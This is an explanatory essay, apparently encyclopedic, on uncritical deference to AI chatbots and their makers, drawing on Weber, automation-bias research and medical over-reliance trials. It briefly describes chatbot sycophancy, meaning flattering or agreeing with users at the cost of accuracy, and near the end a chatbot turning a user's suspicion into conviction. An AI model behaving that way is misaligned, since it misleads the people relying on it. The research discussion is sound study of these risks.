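# Cult-like deference to AI and its developers, and how it differs from reasoned trust

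## What deference, trust and cult mean

Cult-like deference to artificial intelligence (AI) is the uncritical acceptance of answers and instructions from AI systems or their developers, in ways that resemble a follower's devotion to a leader. The phrase is loose and needs care because deference covers very different cases. People defer when they adopt another's answer, judgement or instruction because of who or what gave it, instead of making their own assessment. A patient does this by taking the tablets a doctor prescribed without reading the trials behind them. So does someone who asks a chatbot, a computer program that converses in everyday language, for permission before ordinary decisions about money, relationships and the day's routine.

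Some real users address a chatbot as an authority over them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. In one group of conversations, users called the chatbot "Master", "owner" or "guru", asked it "can I" and "may I", and told it "you know better than me". This description comes from software that summarises groups of similar conversations so that nobody has to read private ones, and it reveals little about why any one person wrote that way. Severe cases are rare. The most common serious risk in the study, that a conversation would badly distort the user's beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

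Sharma and colleagues consider deference harmful when a person ends up with false beliefs, makes value judgements that are not authentically their own, or acts against their own values. They don't consider deference harmful in itself. Children defer to their parents, and some adults choose relationships in which they give up authority. Losing a skill is not enough to count as harm either. For example, someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation is no worse off in their sense.

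That test concerns outcomes, but deference can also be judged by its basis. The doctor is trained, licensed and answerable to a regulator. The prescription covers one condition, and a patient who develops a rash will call the surgery. The user who asks permission for everything has set no such limits, and it is hard to say what expertise could settle whether to see a friend tonight. But someone who asks a well-tested AI system whether two medicines interact may have better reason to defer than a patient who keeps taking a tablet that plainly makes them ill because the doctor said so. AI now outperforms people at many tasks, and refusing to defer to it can be a mistake. The faulty kind of deference is *uncritical deference*, in which a person disregards evidence of error and the limits of the source's competence.

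### Reliance and trust

*Reliance* on something, such as an alarm clock, means acting on the expectation that it will work, without believing that it has goodwill or obligations. Most philosophers hold that trust is reliance plus something more. Carolyn McLeod, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, explains the difference with the philosopher Annette Baier's observation that a broken alarm clock can disappoint us but only someone we trusted can betray us. Trusting people means counting on both their competence and their willingness, and accepting some risk that either will fall short, so someone who monitors a person's every step may be relying on that person but is hardly trusting them.

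We usually trust a particular person to do a particular thing, such as look after a child or give honest advice, without needing to think that person competent at everything. *Reasoned trust* is limited in the same way. It is based on evidence of reliability, extends only as far as that evidence supports, and would change if the evidence did.

People disagree about whether anyone can trust a machine in the full sense. *Will Power Return to the Clouds?* (Torkestani and Mansouri, 2025) recounts the philosopher Mark Ryan's argument that machines lack moral agency, so people can only rely on them. The paper adds that people blend trust and reliance in practice. In one study, fighter pilots likened immature AI copilots to children who must earn their autonomy. If Ryan is right, a person who feels betrayed by a chatbot is either mistaken about what it is or really angry with the company behind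 it, whose staff did have obligations.

### Why a chatbot is not like a calculator

Today's chatbots run on large language models. Developers first train a model on a huge amount of text, which teaches it to continue a passage plausibly. They then adjust it, in part using people's ratings of its replies. A second model learns from these ratings which replies people prefer, and developers use its scores to train the first. Sharma and colleagues note that developers now also train on synthetic examples written to fit a stated code of conduct, but that human ratings remain central. People tend to rate replies by how much they please them at the time, which can teach a model *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

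A calculator also produces answers that its user accepts without working them out. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) classes it with maps and clocks, as a tool that helps people to know things without being an authority on anything. People learn from experience how far to rely on such tools. In the paper's example, a washing machine predicts when its cycle will end, and after a few weeks of late finishes its owner discounts the prediction. Users can also see from a calculator's keys what kinds of question it can and can't answer.

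A chatbot accepts any question, and it sounds about as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. Many of its answers cannot be checked against a later result. If it tells a user that a sister's silence was a form of punishment, nothing that happens later that week will show whether it was right. Many chatbots also display steps that read like a person thinking aloud, but studies have found that these steps do not always match the process that produced the answer. Users rarely check answers even when checking is easy. Lack and colleagues cite research on the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results, in which fewer than one searcher in a hundred clicked through to confirm that the summary matched its source. Some of those searchers surely did not care enough to check, so the figure is weak evidence of trust, but it does show how rarely users get the experience they would need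 to learn when to doubt.

Lack and colleagues believe that language models reproduce patterns without understanding meaning. Many researchers would dispute that, but the contrast with the calculator doesn't depend on it. A system could understand a great deal and still be much better on some questions than on others, while answering them all in the same tone. Lack and colleagues also do not rule out deferring to a chatbot. They take from philosophy the definition of an *epistemic authority* as a source that a rational person judges more likely to reach the right answer than that person would be alone. On a stricter version, the authority's view replaces the person's own weighing of the evidence instead of adding to it. A chatbot can be an epistemic authority for a limited task. For example, a researcher may let one summarise articles they have already chosen, knowing that it will not flag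 missing articles and that the summary needs checking against the originals.

### Weber's three kinds of authority

Authority can mean being more likely to be right, or it can mean getting people to do as they are told. The standard account of the second kind comes from the German sociologist Max Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*. Weber defines power as the probability that someone can carry out their will despite resistance, and authority more narrowly as the probability that a given group will obey a given command with at least minimal willingness. People obey in this sense when they act on a command because it is a command, whatever they think of its content. Weber distinguishes authority from mere influence, including influence gained through skill in discussion. By that standard, a chatbot that persuades a user has influence, while a chatbot whose user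 asks its permission and then does as told has something closer to authority.

Weber thought that habit and self-interest alone cannot sustain an authority, and that the people who obey it must also believe it is legitimate. He sorted the grounds for that belief into three types.

- Traditional authority rests on the sanctity of custom. The patriarch of a household is the example in Weber's lecture *Politics as a Vocation*: family members obey him because people in his position have always had obedience, and custom binds him too.
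- Legal-rational authority rests on rules. A taxpayer obeys a tax inspector because of the office the inspector holds, and only in matters that belong to the office.
- Charismatic authority rests on devotion to a person whom followers believe to have exceptional gifts. Prophets and war heroes have it, and Weber's examples include Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism.

Weber defined charisma by how followers regard a leader, whatever the leader is really like. He counted Joseph Smith as charismatic while allowing that Smith might have been a swindler. A leader is likely to lose charisma after going too long without success, and above all without benefiting the followers. Charismatic authority is also not limited to one area of life, so a prophet can give orders about a follower's marriage, which a tax inspector could not do to a taxpayer without overstepping.

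Scholars disagree about where AI fits among Weber's three types of authority. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) classes AI in government as legal-rational authority, a continuation of the bureaucracy Weber described. On this view, the software has no moral standing, and responsibility runs through officials up to elected representatives. Someone who complies with a computer-generated letter about a benefit claim is therefore obeying the benefits office. Torkestani and Mansouri think Weber's types don't account for the opacity of modern computing, and add a "rational-technical" authority whose legitimacy comes from statistical precision and a claim to objectivity. The preprint *Beyond Weber's Disenchantment* also finds that AI fits none of the three types, since people come to depend on it for knowledge through thoroughly rational processes.

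Other writers describe AI's authority as charismatic. Barisione (2026), in *Charismatic machines*, argues that generative AI gains authority by convincingly acting as if it understands, and that people misperceive it as both human-like and superhuman. This authority is unstable because the same people turn to blame when they detect bias or deception. The religion scholar Morgan Shipley (2026), in *The Guru in Your Pocket*, points out that a prophet's followers recognise the prophet together, whereas a chatbot gains authority with one user at a time, through replies that fit that user's circumstances. This differs from Weber's account, in which charisma belongs to an individual personality and binds followers into an emotional community.

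Much of the disagreement goes away once the setting is specified, since dealing with AI in a benefits office is different from talking to it privately at midnight. Weber himself expected real cases to mix his types. His point about competence is the most useful part of his account for telling warranted deference from unwarranted deference. A doctor's authority is limited to medicine, while some users grant a chatbot authority without limits. In that respect, the chatbot's authority looks more like a prophet's than an inspector's, however much computation lies behind it.

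### The word "cult"

Sociologists of religion once used "cult" as a neutral technical term, alongside "church", "sect" and "denomination"; in one early scheme it meant a small, loosely organised group built around private belief. The sociologist James Richardson describes how the popular meaning has since displaced the technical one, and some scholars want the word kept out of court proceedings for that reason. Barker (2014), in *The Not-So-New Religious Movements*, explains that in everyday speech the label already implies brainwashing, financial rackets and abuse, so a researcher cannot start from it when investigating whether a group does these things. Since the 1970s most scholars in the field have therefore preferred "new religious movement", which Barker defines as a religion whose members are mostly first-generation converts. Opponents of such groups call the newer term a euphemism,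 and some former members find that the old word describes what happened to them. Scholars who do try to define a cult usually look for intense devotion to a leader or idea together with strong control over members, though their lists of features differ. Most chatbot users belong to no such group, so "cult-like" is at best a comparison, and it is informative only if the speaker names the features being compared.

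### Weizenbaum, Ellul and Postman

People have worried about deference to computers for almost as long as they have conversed with them. In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, a program whose best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. It matched keywords in what the user typed and rearranged the sentence by a fixed rule, turning a remark about being unhappy into a question about how long the unhappiness had lasted. ELIZA understood nothing, as Weizenbaum said, but people still confided in it. His secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room while she used it, and some psychiatrists proposed that something similar might one day treat patients.

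These reactions troubled Weizenbaum enough that he wrote *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He grants that artificial intelligence may be possible but argues that people should still never hand important decisions to computers, because a computer will always lack compassion and wisdom. He distinguishes deciding, which is calculation that a programmer can automate, from choosing, which takes judgement. His objection would hold even if a machine were right more often than any judge, so a person who accepts it will reject some deference that would pass a test of reliability.

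The French sociologist Jacques Ellul had already made a broader case in *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954. By "technique" Ellul meant every method that people adopt for its efficiency, in administration and propaganda as much as in engineering. Once efficiency is the standard, he argued, people have little real choice of method and merely ratify the most efficient one. He also thought that technique had emptied the world of sacred things, and that people, unable to live without them, had come to revere technique itself. The American critic Neil Postman developed this idea in *Technopoly* (1992), his name for a culture that looks to technology for authority and takes orders from it. Postman noticed how often officials said that "the computer" had determined something, and compared the phrase to an appeal to God's will, which likewise hides the person who made the decision.

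Ellul and Postman wrote about whole societies, and neither helps much in deciding whether to accept a particular answer from a particular machine. Postman's remark about the missing official is still useful, though, because it separates two things that people conflate when they talk about "trusting AI".

### The systems and the people who build them

A person can defer to an AI system, to the people who build it, or to both. Many people follow a chatbot's advice but think poorly of the company that sells it, while others closely follow a founder's predictions but seldom use the product. Barker similarly warns students of religion to distinguish between a movement, its leaders and its ordinary members, because observers often attribute the traits of one to another.

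Deference to AI and deference to its developers are still connected. Whoever trains a chatbot decides which replies to reward and which subjects to block, so Torkestani and Mansouri describe a handful of private firms as de facto arbiters of truth. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) makes a related argument about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks rather than only answering questions. It argues that human subordinates often stall, so the formal right to give an order has never guaranteed obedience, whereas agents have no such tendency, so control passes to whoever designs and configures them. Real agents may be less obedient than that, but their settings would still matter, and most users never see them.

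Some scholars of religion think that reverence for AI extends to its makers. The University of Groningen's *Is AI a Religion?* complains that AI raises figures such as Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk above the role of technologist. Prohl (2026), in *AI and Religion*, finds the religious element more in how people talk about AI than in any worship of machines, and quotes Altman's phrase "magical intelligence in the sky". Both sources interpret public language and don't measure how many people hold such attitudes. Still, it is an error to treat trust in a product as grounds for trusting its maker. A model's good record on tax law is a reason to consult it about tax, but not to believe its maker's economic forecasts or assume that the company will keep its promises.

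## Why people accept a machine's answers and instructions

Suppose a self-employed woman asks a chatbot whether the rent on her spare room counts as a business expense. The reply arrives in seconds, in clear prose, and cites a tax rule. People who write fluently and in detail usually know their subject, so the reply looks competent. Checking it would mean finding and reading the rule, which might take an hour, and she asked the chatbot to save that time. She enters the deduction and feels surer about it than before, although she has learned nothing about how reliable the chatbot is on tax.

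None of these steps is foolish. Nobody can check everything, and if the chatbot is good at tax questions, she has saved an hour at little risk. But a wrong reply could have been just as fluent, tedious to check and reassuring. Psychologists have studied these steps for decades, first with cockpit instruments and statistical forecasts, and more recently with chatbots they have rigged to give wrong answers.

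### Automation bias and the machine heuristic

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output over other available evidence, even when the output is wrong. Researchers first described it in aviation. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor the gauges of a simple flight simulator, some with a computer aid that announced events needing a response. Students without the aid caught 97% of the events, while students with it caught only 59% of those it failed to announce. Besides these errors of omission, students with the aid made errors of commission by following wrong prompts that the gauges contradicted. A chatbot can lead to both kinds of error. A patient may never ask about a side effect that the chatbot left out, or may take a wrong dose it suggested even though the leaflet in the box gives the right one.

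The *machine heuristic* may partly explain the errors called automation bias. The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar uses this term for a mental shortcut, the assumption that something must be precise, objective and free of human error because a machine produced it. In 2019 Sundar and Jinyoung Kim tested the idea on 160 people, who chatted online with either a human or a machine travel agent. Those who believed most strongly in the shortcut were more willing to give their credit card number to the machine. The shortcut works well for arithmetic but is less reliable for tax questions, because a language model can state a rule precisely and still get it wrong.

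The style of a reply can also make people more likely to accept it. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* compared a neutral AI adviser with one whose style suggested social understanding. When participants had started with the right answer and the adviser recommended a wrong one, they switched in 24.2% of cases under the neutral style and 32.3% under the sociable one. They switched from a wrong answer to a right one in 26.3% of cases under the neutral style and 39.4% under the sociable one. The sociable style made participants easier to persuade but did not reliably improve their ability to tell good advice from bad.

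Some apparent automation bias has little to do with machines. Susanne Gaube and colleagues gave physicians advice on medical images that humans had written, and told some of them that it came from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) recounts that wrong advice made the physicians less accurate whether or not they were told it came from an AI. An experiment that only compares wrong AI advice with no advice cannot show how much of the harm wrong advice from a person would also have caused.

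### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

In experiments by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015), participants could bet money on a statistical model's forecasts or on a human's, often their own. Those who had seen the model make mistakes chose it less often, even though it was more accurate than they were, and they were more forgiving of their own mistakes. The researchers called this *algorithm aversion*. It suggests that people do not simply revere machines, since they would then stick with them after a mistake.

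Four years later Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported that people prefer advice from algorithms to the same advice from people. Their measure was the *weight of advice*, the share of the distance towards the advice that a person moves after hearing it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The weight a person gives to advice is how far they move toward it from their first guess, as a share of the full distance. It is 0 if they ignore the advice and 1 if they adopt it outright. Someone who first guesses 100, hears 140 and settles on 130 has moved 30 of a possible 40, a weight of 0.75. In one experiment, 202 people guessed how heavy a stranger was from a photograph. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound too low. People who thought it came from an algorithm gave it a weight of 0.45, and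 people who thought it came from other participants gave it 0.30. People also gave more weight to advice they thought came from an algorithm when they forecast the ranking of pop songs and guessed how attractive one stranger would find another.

A weight of 0.45 was, if anything, too low. Someone advised by a single random stranger does best on average to give that advice the same weight as their own estimate, 0.5, whereas this advice averaged the guesses of 415 people. The participants who favoured the algorithm therefore made the smaller mistake. National security professionals, who make forecasts regularly, gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did and were less accurate as a result. People tend to under-use advice in general. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 datasets and found that people moved 32% of the way towards the advice of advisers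 whose descriptions suggested low quality, 37% for neutral descriptions and 48% for those that suggested high quality.

The two findings conflict less than their names suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that people in Dietvorst's control groups, who had not seen the model err, chose it more often than themselves or another person. In Logg's own experiments, people's preference for the algorithm weakened when the alternative was their own judgement, because most people overrate it.

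Later reviews found that the task also matters. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) pooled 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People favoured AI, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, when it seemed more capable than humans and the task did not seem to need tailoring to an individual. Otherwise they favoured humans, by half a standard deviation. People tend to prefer AI for forecasting a product's sales and dating a painting, according to a summary by the business school MIT Sloan. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) found a small average aversion to AI across two decades of experiments on consumers. The aversion was weaker in more realistic studies and had almost vanished in the most recent years.

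In the first of these reviews, how capable the AI *seems* is what counts. A person may favour an AI that is bad at the task or refuse one that is good at it, so neither aversion nor appreciation shows whether deference is warranted. The weight of advice has the same limitation, because it measures only how far someone moved toward the advice, and a high weight is desirable when the advice is good.

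### Why acceptance rates mislead

Studies of chatbots often report how many of an AI's answers people accept, but this rate doesn't show how well people tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose an AI gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and a user accepts 76 of the right ones and 15 of the wrong ones. The user accepts 91% of the answers overall but is poor at telling which are wrong. *Over-reliance*, the share of the AI's errors that the user accepts, is 15 out of 20, or 75%. *Under-reliance*, the share of right answers that the user rejects, is 4 out of 80, or 5%.

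The harm from such a habit depends on how accurate the AI is. With a model that is right 95 times in 100, the same user would accept about 94 answers, of which only about four would be wrong. The user would be no more careful than before and would have fewer chances to discover that care was needed.

Even a measured rate of over-reliance can overstate an AI's influence, because people also make mistakes of their own. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists diagnosed cases both with and without AI. The AI displayed a wrong prediction 120 times, and the pathologists' diagnosis matched it 93 times, an apparent over-reliance rate of 78%. But in 81 of those 93 cases, the diagnosis had also been wrong without the AI. The diagnosis changed from right to wrong in only 12. The pathologists had been right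 without the AI in at most 39 of the 120 cases, so the corrected rate is at least 31%, which is still not small.

The best study designs therefore record a person's answer before showing the AI's advice. Researchers can then measure how often people switched when they were wrong and the AI was right, and how often they kept their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. A perfect user would score 100% on both.

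### What happens when the advice is wrong

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, so that it overrides the person's own intuition and reasoning. They contrast this with offloading, in which someone uses a tool such as a calculator for one part of a problem and stays in charge of the rest. Their participants worked on seven puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, though most people first think of ten.

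In the first experiment, 359 people worked on puzzles in a laboratory. About a third had no AI, and the others could open a chatbot beside any puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer on some puzzles and argue confidently for the obvious but wrong answer on others. Participants opened it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed right answers 92.7% of the time and wrong ones 79.8% of the time. People without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Those with access were also more confident (77 out of 100, compared with 65 for those without), and their confidence did not fall reliably as the number of wrong answers rose.

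The 79.8% figure needs the same correction as the pathologists' 78%, because the chatbot's wrong answers were mistakes people tend to make on this type of puzzle, and people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence that the advice did harm. It was also reasonable to expect the chatbot to be right, since nobody had warned the participants about the hidden instructions and current models solve such puzzles easily.

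That defence is weaker for the third experiment, which had 450 participants. Some of them earned money for each right answer and were told after every puzzle whether they had solved it. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group without money or feedback. So even with money at stake and regular feedback, people who consulted the chatbot followed most of its wrong answers. Shaw and Nave also found that people who trusted AI more followed wrong advice more often, and that in the first experiment people who did better on a short reasoning test followed it less often.

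Confidence rose even more steeply in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026). Across five experiments, 3,132 people answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers picked details that rarely appear in text online and a model that almost always got them wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. In a later experiment with no money at stake, access to AI lowered the share of right answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100. Paying people for right answers and fining them for wrong ones made them consult the AI less often and answer somewhat more accurately, but they still declined far fewer questions than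 people without AI.

The participants did not know that the advice was usually wrong, so relying on it may have been sensible given what they knew. Marcoccia and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that the wrong advice rules out explaining the result as sensible delegation to a reliable tool. Their last experiment is harder to explain as delegation, because participants did not choose to delegate anything. The advice appeared on screen without anyone requesting it, much as summaries do above search results. People without money at stake declined only 1% of the questions when it appeared, compared with 35% when no advice appeared.

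#### Doctors and patients

Professional knowledge only partly protects people from accepting a machine's wrong answers. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The review cautions that these figures do not transfer directly to a hospital, because the AI was simulated and the researchers chose its error rate.

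Training in AI doesn't fully protect people from accepting its errors either. The trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan in 2025, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included judging AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the recommendations in three cases contained planted errors. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other doctors. The trial shows that errors in the recommendations made the doctors' reasoning worse, but because both groups had AI, it doesn't show whether the misled doctors would have done better without it.

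In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered 736 dermatology questions on their own. They then saw an AI's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported it, and could revise their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When they had been wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 64.3% of the time. When they had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6% of the time, whereas blind deference would have brought that figure close to zero.

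When doctors saw no support for a wrong AI answer in its sources, they kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases, but they kept it in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one source supported the AI. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not control which sources looked supportive, so doctors already inclined to agree with the AI may have been more likely to see support in its sources. Still, these doctors checked the AI's answers against their sources, as careful users should, and the check misled them.

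Acting on a wrong answer can also produce evidence that seems to confirm it. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI wrongly labelled certain patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most of the physicians gave those patients more doses, and then judged the drug more effective for them. The extra doses presumably gave the physicians more recoveries to credit to the drug. Their attitudes to AI did not affect their dosing or their judgments. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, by contrast, trust in AI predicted who would follow bad advice.

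Patients are less able to check a medical answer. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), 300 people evaluated medical answers written by doctors and by a language model. They rated the model's inaccurate answers about as highly as the doctors' answers and said they would probably follow the inaccurate ones. Stated intentions are weaker evidence than behaviour, and current systems have long surpassed the model tested.

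Evidence from ordinary clinical work is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested a chatbot that gave specialists assessments of patients coming from primary care. Software could barely distinguish these specialists' notes from those of colleagues who worked without the chatbot, which suggests that the specialists did not simply copy its assessments. No one had planted errors in the chatbot's output, so the trial is better evidence about copying in general than about how the doctors would have responded to a serious mistake.

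### Displayed reasoning

Lack and colleagues argue that the reasoning steps many chatbots display mostly make uncritical acceptance more likely, even though a user who sees the steps can spot a bad one. The steps read like someone deliberating, with assumptions made, reconsidered and revised, which encourages users to see a mind at work. This alone does not produce deference, since other people have minds too and we would not ask most of them to calculate a drug dose. But it makes the chatbot look like something that could judge a difficult case. On this argument, people defer because they believe the apparent mind is a superior one that combines a machine's precision with human understanding.

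Lack and colleagues expect users who see a model this way to overestimate the range of its competence. People may think a system that detects pneumonia well on chest scans is good at diagnosis in general, because a person with that skill would usually have others. They also cite a study in which clinicians saw AI explanations that contradicted known medical facts, and some concluded that "the model must know something I don't".

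This is an argument, not an experiment, and its two claims need separate evidence. One is that people defer because they see the AI as superior, not merely because they see it as having a mind. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related risk, that people overestimate what AI systems can do and so trust their outputs too much. This is consistent with the claim but does not test it. The overview also notes that Shaw and Nave did not test whether human-like cues cause cognitive surrender.

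The other claim is that displayed reasoning increases deference. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested this with 752 people who played hiring managers and rated candidates on education and experience with an AI's help. Halfway through, participants also received a score for personality fit, which mattered more than education or experience, and learned that the AI did not have it. In this second half, participants who saw only the AI's recommendation agreed with it 77.3% of the time. Agreement was 81.3% among those who also saw a short display of reasoning and 81.7% among those who saw a long one. The personality score improved everyone's accuracy, but by 18.2 points without displayed reasoning and only 15.0 points with the long version.

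So displayed reasoning made people defer more when they had good grounds to defer less. The effect was modest, and the experiment does not show that the reasoning worked by making the AI look like a mind. People may have found the reasons persuasive. In the first half of the experiment, when the AI had all the information participants had, following it more closely made them slightly more accurate. Lack and colleagues want to discourage models from giving users reasons at all. That looks too strong given the dermatology trial, where the AI displayed its sources and doctors could use them to check its answers. Doctors who found no support in the sources rejected almost all of the AI's wrong answers.

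### From answers to instructions

A user who accepts a wrong answer about a tax rule believes something false, but people can follow an instruction while believing it is wrong. The most famous evidence comes from Stanley Milgram, a Yale psychologist who recruited volunteers in the early 1960s for what he called a study of memory. Each volunteer was told to give a stranger an electric shock for every wrong answer, rising from 15 to 450 volts. The shocks were fake and the stranger was an accomplice. When a volunteer hesitated, the experimenter used up to four prompts, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on". In the version published in 1963, 26 of 40 men continued to the 450-volt switch.

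Milgram thought that the volunteers had entered an "agentic state", in which people see themselves as instruments of someone else's will and no longer feel responsible. The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue instead that people carry on when they identify with the experimenter and believe in the cause, here the progress of science, and stop when they identify more with the victim. They call this "engaged followership". If people were submitting to authority, the experimenter's fourth and bluntest prompt should work best. But when Jerry Burger partly repeated the experiment in 2009, everyone who heard that prompt refused to go on. In a milder online task that Haslam, Reicher and Megan Birney published in 2014, people also persisted more after an appeal to the needs of the research than after a direct order.

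Robots can get people to comply too, at least for a while. Derek Cormier and colleagues at the University of Manitoba (2013) asked people to rename computer files by hand, in ever larger batches, for up to 80 minutes. When participants wanted to stop, a human experimenter or a small humanoid robot urged them to continue. Of those supervised by the human, 86% lasted the full time, compared with 46% of those supervised by the robot. The study had only 27 participants, and the task was dull but harmless. Tomasz Grzyb, Konrad Maj and Dariusz Doliński (2023) followed Milgram's design more closely. They had a robot or a human tell people to press ten buttons that supposedly gave another person shocks. In both groups, 90% pressed all ten.

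Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology (2016) studied whether people would follow a robot when doing so could be dangerous. A robot led each of 26 participants to a meeting room, making obvious mistakes along the way for half of them. Then smoke filled the corridor and an alarm sounded. All 26 followed the robot towards an unfamiliar exit instead of leaving by the door they had come in through. In small follow-up tests, some people followed the robot even when it directed them to a dark room with furniture blocking the way.

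The participants in Robinette's experiment had reasons to cooperate that had little to do with the robot, so following it was not necessarily submission to a machine. They had volunteered to help researchers, the robot was evidently part of the research, and a sign identified it as an emergency guide. Someone who assumes that a university would not put a defective guide in a burning building is trusting the university. Under Weber's definition, authority requires people to obey a command because it is a command, and neither Robinette's experiment nor Cormier's can show that participants did so.

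Research on language models has tested advice more often than orders. Margarita Leib and colleagues (2024) had people roll a die in private and report the result, with higher numbers earning more money. Some participants first read advice written by a language model or a human. Advice that encouraged lying increased lying about as much whichever source it came from, even when people knew that a machine had written it. Advice that encouraged honesty had no effect from either source. People who were simply deferring to an adviser would have followed both kinds of advice, so the results suggest that some participants wanted an excuse to lie more than they wanted to be told what to do.

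Most chatbot users who do as they are told are probably also cooperating rather than obeying. They opened the program themselves, and its instructions usually serve a goal of theirs, such as repairing a boiler or finishing an essay. That doesn't make their deference reasoned, because willing helpers can ignore evidence of error as thoroughly as people who merely obey. On Haslam and Reicher's account, Milgram's volunteers gave what they took to be dangerous shocks because they trusted the scientist to know that doing so was worthwhile.

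### What reduces over-reliance, and at what cost

If people accept wrong answers because checking takes effort, an obvious remedy is to make them think before they see the answer. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tried this with 199 people who chose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. Some had to decide for themselves before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately. They helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than people who don't, and participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) also says that such measures can curb over-reliance but require more effort. A company that sells a chatbot has little commercial reason to add a step its customers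 dislike.

Having people answer before they see the AI's advice doesn't solve the problem either. The doctors in the dermatology trial wrote down their own answers first, and so did the hiring managers who made too little use of information only they had. A first answer gives people something to compare with the advice, but they still have to judge which is better.

Information about errors helps with that judgement. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that students who classified tissue samples for a made-up disease took on less of an AI's bias after a warning that it could be wrong. Money and immediate feedback worked better still in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, because people rejected more wrong answers and also followed slightly more right ones, 92.2% against 87.6% without them. But someone has to know the right answer to give that feedback, and people mostly ask a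 chatbot because they don't know the answer themselves.

Another AI can stand in for that missing judge. In the trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians received recommendations from ChatGPT, with errors planted in half of the cases. Some also saw ChatGPT's accuracy in tests and, on each recommendation, a traffic light that summarised ratings from three different language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. The planted errors probably make the remedy look better than it is, since other models have a good chance of catching them, whereas the light would turn green if all of the models shared a mistake.

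An AI can also withhold its answer when it is unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians deciding on treatment for a serious lung condition. Without AI, they were right 62% of the time. Inaccurate AI lowered their accuracy, and letting it abstain partly restored their accuracy, to 55%. But when the AI abstained, clinicians were more likely to undertreat patients, perhaps because they took the lack of an answer as a sign that little was wrong.

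Any measure that makes people more sceptical may also make them reject good advice. The dermatology trial by Chanda and colleagues allows a rough estimate of this effect. The AI was right and the doctors wrong on 171 occasions, and the reverse was true on 48. When no source seemed to support the AI, doctors accepted only 34% of its corrections and gave up 8% of their own right answers. When a source did seem to support it, they accepted 77% of its corrections and gave up 65% of their right answers. If doctors had followed the sceptical pattern in every disagreement, they would have gained about 58 right answers and lost 4. If they had followed the trusting pattern, they would have gained about 131 and lost 31. With an AI this good, the trusting doctors would have ended up with many more right answers overall, though they would also have abandoned a correct answer about eight times as often.

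## How a chatbot becomes an authority over its user

In most experiments on over-reliance, researchers plant a wrong answer and count how many people accept it. But in long private conversations, the error often starts with the user, and the chatbot helps turn their suspicion into a conviction by agreeing with it.

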